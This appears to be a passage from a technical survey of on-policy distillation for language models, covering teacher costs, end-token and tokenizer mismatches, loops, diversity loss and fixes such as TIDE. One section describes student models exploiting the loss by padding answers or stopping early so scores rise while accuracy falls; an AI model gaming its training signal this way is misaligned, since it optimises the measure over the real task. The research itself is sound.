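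The experiment's published error margins come from repeated trials of the trained students and don't include variation between training runs. As in Li's experiment, distillation began without a behaviour cloning stage. Gao and colleagues also found that a modest share of full on-policy data improved a mixture of the four types, especially late in training. This suggests that the weakness of full on-policy data comes partly from a poor start rather than the method itself.

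### Teacher calls per trajectory

The designs place very different demands on the teacher. The table assumes a task of 40 turns and, for SCoRe, one mistake.

| Design | Turns the teacher writes | Other work for the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 40 | None |
| One random handover in the first 30 turns | About 25 | None |
| Turn-level or trajectory-level mixing | 40 | None |
| Correcting the earliest error | 1 | Reviews the attempt before and after the correction |
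| On-policy distillation | 0 | Reads the trajectory once and returns its probabilities |

Turn-level mixing needs 40 teacher turns whatever the mixing rate, because the teacher also labels the student's turns. A handover uses fewer expert turns per attempt, but Lauffer's filter discards failed attempts after the expert has done the work. In the main collection run with the 32B student, 62% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, each successful trajectory also takes about 40 expert turns.

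SCoRe requires the teacher to write by far the fewest turns. With one correction, each intervention used an average of 811 tokens for maths and 1,260 for search, including the text the teacher had to read. Software repair tasks are much longer, and reviewing 40 turns of code would take far more tokens.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) counts everything the teacher generates, including output that a filter later discards. It finds that the teacher seldom needs to finish the task. In question answering with web search, most of the benefit came from the first two or three teacher turns after a handover. In a simulated household, five turns worked better than one and were nearly as accurate as full continuations, with 22% fewer teacher tokens. Short continuations also beat the best result from full demonstrations, at an estimated teacher cost 20% lower for question answering and 83%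 lower for command-line tasks.

Having the teacher take a few consecutive turns also costs less than having it take the same number at separate points. Each time the teacher takes over from a new student, it has to process the whole history first. For the turns that follow, the provider can reuse most of that work, and it typically charges about a tenth of the normal input price for text it has already processed.

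## Recognising and repairing a failing run

A distillation run can go wrong even as its training loss improves. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a capable student trained only on problems it could not yet solve. Its divergence from the teacher fell during training, but so did its accuracy on new problems. It is therefore worth tracking not only the loss but also accuracy on new problems, answer length, the share of answers that hit the length limit and the share that contain loops.

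### Bad advice on unfamiliar prefixes

The answers in that experiment contained wrong steps, since the student was failing the problems. The teacher scored only what came after a wrong step, so its scores could not correct the step itself and may have reinforced the approach the student had taken. Training directly on the reference solutions did not fix this either.

*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's probabilities after a wrong step as a mixture of continuing the argument and correcting it. Reverse KL gives the correction little weight because the student rarely writes it.

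Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, propose a test for bad advice that only requires a way to grade answers. Let $\bar r$ be the average of $\log(\pi_E/\pi_\theta)$ over the tokens of an answer. The teacher's informativeness is

$$I=\mathbb E\big[\bar r\mid \text{right answer}\big]-\mathbb E\big[\bar r\mid \text{wrong answer}\big].$$

If right answers average −0.3 and wrong ones −0.2, then $I=-0.1$, and training pushes harder against the right answers.

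One repair is to keep the student's text closer to what a teacher might write. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled the student's answers using top-p sampling with $p=0.9$, which removes very improbable tokens. With ordinary one-token scores, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 20.4% to 21.6%. Fu and colleagues also found that gaps between the models' log-probabilities were more extreme late in long answers. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) therefore proposes training on only the first part of each answer at first, then lengthening that part in steps.

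### A few tokens that dominate the update

One-token scores vary so much that a small share of positions can dominate training. In one run in *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the 1% of tokens with the most negative scores supplied nearly half of the gradient. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026; not the paper by Wang and colleagues) examined 5.24 million positions in maths answers and found that the 20% with the highest reverse KL carried 94% of the loss.

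A large score doesn't always mark an important mistake. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) found that differences in wording or formatting received large scores even when the mathematical idea was the same. A quick check is to read the tokens with the largest scores in a few answers.

Fu and colleagues replace the single token with the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each prefix. They rescale both models' probabilities so that each set adds up to 1, and then compute the reverse KL over this short list $S$:

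$$\sum_{a\in S}\hat\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_E(a\mid s)} .$$

Training collapsed quickly without the rescaling. A likely reason is that tokens outside the list then add nothing to the loss. If the teacher puts nearly all its probability on the list, the unscaled sum is smallest when the student gives each listed token only $1/e$ (about 37%) of the teacher's probability. The loss therefore pushes the remaining probability, roughly 63% of the student's total, onto tokens the teacher gives almost no probability.

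But rescaling can hide a large mismatch between the two models. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 50% each and the student gives them 0.1% each. After rescaling, their probabilities for these tokens are identical, although the student almost never generates either. Yu and colleagues avoid this by using forward KL and leaving the student's probabilities unscaled, which adds a penalty of $-\log 0.002$, about 6.2, in this example.

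On its own, the short list lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 20.4% to 17.7%, but with top-p sampling it raised accuracy to 23.6%. Fu and colleagues report a headline gain of 19.8%, which is a relative figure. The average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 34.8 to 41.7 when training alternated between maths and household tasks.

### Text that the two models split or end differently

In maths training alone, much of the benefit came from a simpler repair. One-token distillation raised the student's average from 28.2 to 36.4, and ignoring the scores of problematic special tokens raised it further to 40.7. The short-list loss reached 41.7 without that step. (More than three quarters of the gain from ignoring special tokens comes from five extra problems on AIME 2024, so these differences are rough.)

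A teacher's scores for a student's tokens can be meaningless when their tokenizers split the same text at different places. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the student generates the marker that opens its reasoning as three tokens, but the teacher's tokenizer splits the same characters elsewhere, so the student's first token scores badly. *SWE-OPD* (2026) splits the saved text again with the teacher's tokenizer and matches only positions where a teacher token covers exactly the same characters as a student token.

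A mismatch between the teacher's and student's end tokens does more damage. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) distilled a chat-trained Qwen3 teacher into a Qwen3 base model with the same vocabulary. The student ended its answers with an end-of-document token, while the teacher preferred an end-of-turn token, to which the student gave a probability of about $10^{-11}$. Training penalised the student's end token and hardly ever sampled the teacher's. The probability the student gave its own end token at the end of an answer fell from about 0.8 to near zero. Its answers often reached the right result early but continued to the length limit.

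Setting the software to accept either token as a stop signal made almost no difference, because the scores stayed the same. Treating all end tokens as one action and comparing the total probability of stopping fixed the problem. For example, suppose the student gives its own end token a probability of 0.8, and the teacher gives that token 0.001 and the end token it prefers 0.799. The ordinary score for stopping is $\ln(0.001/0.8)$, about −6.7, while the score for the combined action is 0.

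This greatly reduced answer length and the share of cut-off answers in three model families, although Llama 3.2 still wrote much longer answers than its teacher. In Gemma 3, the configuration files of student and teacher list the same end tokens, but the two models give the highest probability to different ones. Comparing the files would therefore miss the fault, which can be found by measuring each model's probability of every end token at the end of the student's answers.

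A token can cause lasting harm only if the answer can't do without it, and few tokens meet that condition. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) set the teacher's log-probability of an ordinary token to −10 whenever the student wrote it. The student stopped using that token and chose others that the teacher accepted.

Merging the end tokens is riskier for agents, because one may end a message and another may hand over to a tool. Even with this correction, one of Yang's runs, with K2-Horizon models, relapsed late in training for unknown reasons, until almost every answer hit the length limit.

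### Answers that grow or shrink to exploit the loss

Wang and colleagues found two ways in which a student's average score can rise while its accuracy falls. The first is padding. If the 100 tokens of a wrong answer score −20 in total, the average is −0.2, and adding 900 filler tokens that score 0 raises it to −0.02. The second is stopping early. A safe opening phrase may score above zero, and a student that stops there skips the reasoning steps that might score badly. In one run, answers grew to the maximum length, and in another they shrank to very short, safe phrases. Plotting length and accuracy alongside the average score reveals both problems.

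This arithmetic doesn't fully explain why a student learns to pad. The loss that Wang and colleagues use credits each token only with its own score, so it doesn't reward a filler token for diluting the average. Yang and colleagues point to a token-level bias. Reverse KL for whole texts favours stopping, because every further token risks more divergence. A loss that treats each position separately leaves out this later divergence. Adding the later scores back, as MiniLLM does, would account for it, but Fu and colleagues show that the worst-case bound on the variance of the updates then grows as $T^4$ instead of $T^2$, a factor of a million at 1,000 tokens.

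Wang and colleagues tested two limits on extreme scores. Clipping cuts off every score at a fixed bound. Log scaling replaces a score $r$ with $\mathrm{sign}(r)\log(1+|r|)$, which turns −9.2 into −2.3 and leaves small scores almost unchanged. The table gives average accuracy over seven maths benchmarks for a Qwen3-1.7B base student, whose accuracy started at 4.5.

| Teacher (its own average) | Raw scores | Clipping | Log scaling |
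|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, after reinforcement learning (50.2) | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning (65.4) | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

The gains range from 0.1 to 2.3 points, and neither limit outperforms the other with both teachers. In its original abstract, *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* claims that these limits "eliminate" length exploitation, but the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, has "alleviate" instead.

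*Demystifying OPD* (2026) reports stronger control of length with a different method, which mixes other data into distillation and adds a KL penalty. Plain distillation suddenly produced many repetitive and cut-off answers in both pairs of models. With the new method, these problems didn't increase in one pair and rose slightly near the end in the other.

### Complete agreement on a loop

Suppose a student model writes "9 8 7 9 8 7 9 8 7". A teacher model that reads this will probably predict another 9, because the text so far makes repetition the most likely continuation. Yu and colleagues found a student that kept repeating the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." Its most probable token matched the teacher's at every position, and the median KL divergence between the two models was 0.0004, which is nearly perfect imitation by the usual measure.

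The share of answers with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% over the run. In a controlled test, 16 repetitions lowered the divergence by a factor of 63. When the teacher decoded greedily from the student's natural loops, it continued the loop 93% of the time. Successful training also lowers the divergence, so detecting this fault requires a measure of the whole text, such as the share of repeated sequences or the grade of the final answer.

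Yu and colleagues propose TIDE, which trains only on positions where the teacher and student disagree strongly. For tokens the student overuses, it replaces the score $r$ with $2(e^{r/2}-1)$, which can't fall below −2. For tokens the student neglects, it applies forward KL to the teacher's 16 most probable tokens. The table shows results for a Qwen3-8B teacher and a Qwen3-1.7B base student on nine maths benchmarks.

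| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens | Answers without a marked final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 6.9% | 22,395 | 65.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.3% | 5,261 | 17.1% |
| TIDE | 20.3% | 7,294 | 5.4% |

With a student and teacher that were more alike, TIDE added only one point, from 45.7% to 46.7%.

TIDE's large gain may come from correcting a mismatch in end tokens. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* used the same student and teacher and found that the two end their answers with different tokens. TIDE shows the student the teacher's preferred tokens directly, including its end token. Differences in set-up also clearly matter a great deal. Plain distillation raised the same base model to about 75% on a MATH benchmark in Wang's experiments, which used other teachers and data. In Yu's experiments, it reached 26.5% and TIDE reached 65.1%. It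 is therefore sensible to align the end tokens before changing the loss.

A second remedy is to stop generating when agreement has lasted suspiciously long. Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, average the divergence over a sliding window and end an answer once the average has stayed below a threshold for several windows in a row. The threshold adapts to recent answers, and the opening of each answer is exempt. Average accuracy rose from 30.27% to 31.08%, and training answers shrank from 1,480 to 596 tokens. Stopping at random points or at a fixed length did worse, so the choice of stopping point matters. The accuracy gain is small, so the saving in computation is the stronger argument for the method.

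### Less varied answers

Reverse KL favours one safe option, which can narrow the range of what a student writes. Fu and colleagues cite the GKD paper's finding that moving from forward to reverse KL made outputs less diverse. They also cite Jin and colleagues (2026), who found reverse KL fragile at positions where the teacher is uncertain and added forward KL there.

The maths results show little harm from this. If a student keeps repeating one approach, the chance that at least one of its eight answers is right should fall. For Yu's more closely matched pair, plain distillation raised that chance from 52.3% to 61.8% and average accuracy from 37.1% to 45.7%, so the gap between the two didn't shrink. In the mismatched pair, average accuracy stayed at 6.9%, but the chance of at least one right answer still rose from 21.1% to 25.3%.

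Accuracy on maths problems is a narrow test of variety, though, because a student could lose much of its range in fiction or conversation and still solve just as many problems. Loss of variety may also come from the teacher. Comparing the entropy of both models at the same prefixes separates the two causes, because if the student's entropy is no lower than the teacher's, the student has only copied the teacher's lack of variety.

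The usual repair is to give the forward KL term more weight. When Yu and colleagues raised this weight in TIDE from 0.25 to 2, the share of distinct four-token sequences rose from 0.145 to 0.417. But loops also became rarer, which by itself raises this share, and the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts showed no clear trend.

### Lost skills

Distillation can damage one skill while it improves another. Fu and colleagues tried adding the student's sampled token to the teacher's short list. When trained on maths alone, the student's maths score averaged 42.9. When training alternated between maths and household tasks, it averaged 26.9, below the 28.2 from before any training, although half of the updates still used maths. The student's success rate on household tasks rose from 21.9% to 94.5%. With the original short list, the student averaged 41.7 in maths in both settings.

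These are single runs, and they show two skills interfering with each other during training, not a skill fading after training has moved on to something else. There is some evidence, though not strong, that distillation helps with that kind of forgetting. Thinking Machines used it to restore most of the instruction-following that a model had lost when trained on company documents. Fu and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who linked reverse KL's tendency to favour a few good options to reduced forgetting in reinforcement learning. But a teacher that preserves old skills may become a poor guide as the student moves into new areas, and Fu and colleagues list long-term learning among the things still to be tested.

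The only reliable check is to rerun the old benchmarks during training. If a score falls, the developer can distil from an earlier version of the model, as GLM-5's developers did.

### Doing better than the teacher

Better settings can fix problems with the scores, end tokens and sampling, but they can't make up for what the teacher lacks. A student with zero loss would copy its teacher exactly, including its mistakes. In practice, a student may still beat its teacher on some tests. With clipping, a chat-trained 1.7B student in Wang's experiments scored 44.4% on AIME 2024 against its teacher's 41.9%, but it equalled or trailed the teacher in three other contests.

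Researchers usually respond by adding rewards for correct results, and this has worked. SCoRe's student did not outscore its much larger teacher until after a stage of reinforcement learning, and then by only about a point.

It is harder to tell whether distillation or reinforcement learning lets a student solve problems that were out of its reach. Wang and colleagues gave each model up to 1,024 tries per problem, and the base model eventually caught up with the students trained by either method. They conclude that both methods only make right answers easier to find. But with so many tries, a model can also succeed by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

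### A state from which the teacher cannot recover

If no continuation can repair a text, the teacher's next token is useless as a label, however good the teacher is. Developers can instead return to an earlier state or end the answer at that point. SCoRe, which returns to the first wrong step, beat behaviour cloning by about three points, but its data also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of going back. Xin's test of early stopping isolates the effect of stopping better, and it showed a gain of less than one point.

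Both remedies keep hopeless states out of the training data, but the student may still reach those states once deployed. The remedies help most when the student can learn to avoid the mistake that leads to such a state. If it can't, the task needs a safeguard outside the model, such as a backup of the files an agent might delete.

### A student too weak for the correction

A strong teacher may recommend steps that the student can't carry out. Song and Zheng cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who studied distillation in pretraining. With the student's size and training data fixed, stronger teachers improved the student up to a point and then made it worse. The best choice of teacher changed when there was more training data.

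Wang and colleagues recommend a teacher closer to the student. Their base student learned slightly more from the 1.7B teacher than from the 4B one, but with clipping the averages were nearly equal, at 28.6 and 28.1. In the paper's text, a student of the 4B teacher stayed near 2% on AIME 2025, but the results table gives 13.5% for the same combination with clipping. When the student was the chat-trained 1.7B model, the 4B teacher was better on three of four contests. A closer teacher can therefore help a weak student at first, but it becomes a handicap as the student improves.

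Informativeness is an uncertain guide to choosing a teacher. The 1.7B teacher after reinforcement learning had a negative value at the start but still produced the best student, so relying on that first measurement would have ruled it out. A short trial with each candidate teacher is safer if it is long enough to show more than early progress. In Wang's experiments, the teachers that produced the fastest early gains soon plateaued.

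### Too little expert time

When the teacher is a model, some evidence supports two ways of saving computation. Xin's early stopping cut the text to be generated and scored by about 60%. Wang and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of answers, one answer to each of many problems led to higher accuracy than two or eight answers to each of fewer problems.

When the expert is a person, labelling only the important positions would help more. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* examined 5.24 million positions and found that teacher and student preferred different tokens at about 14% of them. At ten seconds per label, a person could label that share of a 1,000-token answer in about 23 minutes, while labelling every token would take almost three hours. But finding those positions requires already having a teacher model to compare with the student. Without one, the positions have to be selected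 by the student's uncertainty, which misses mistakes that the student makes with confidence.
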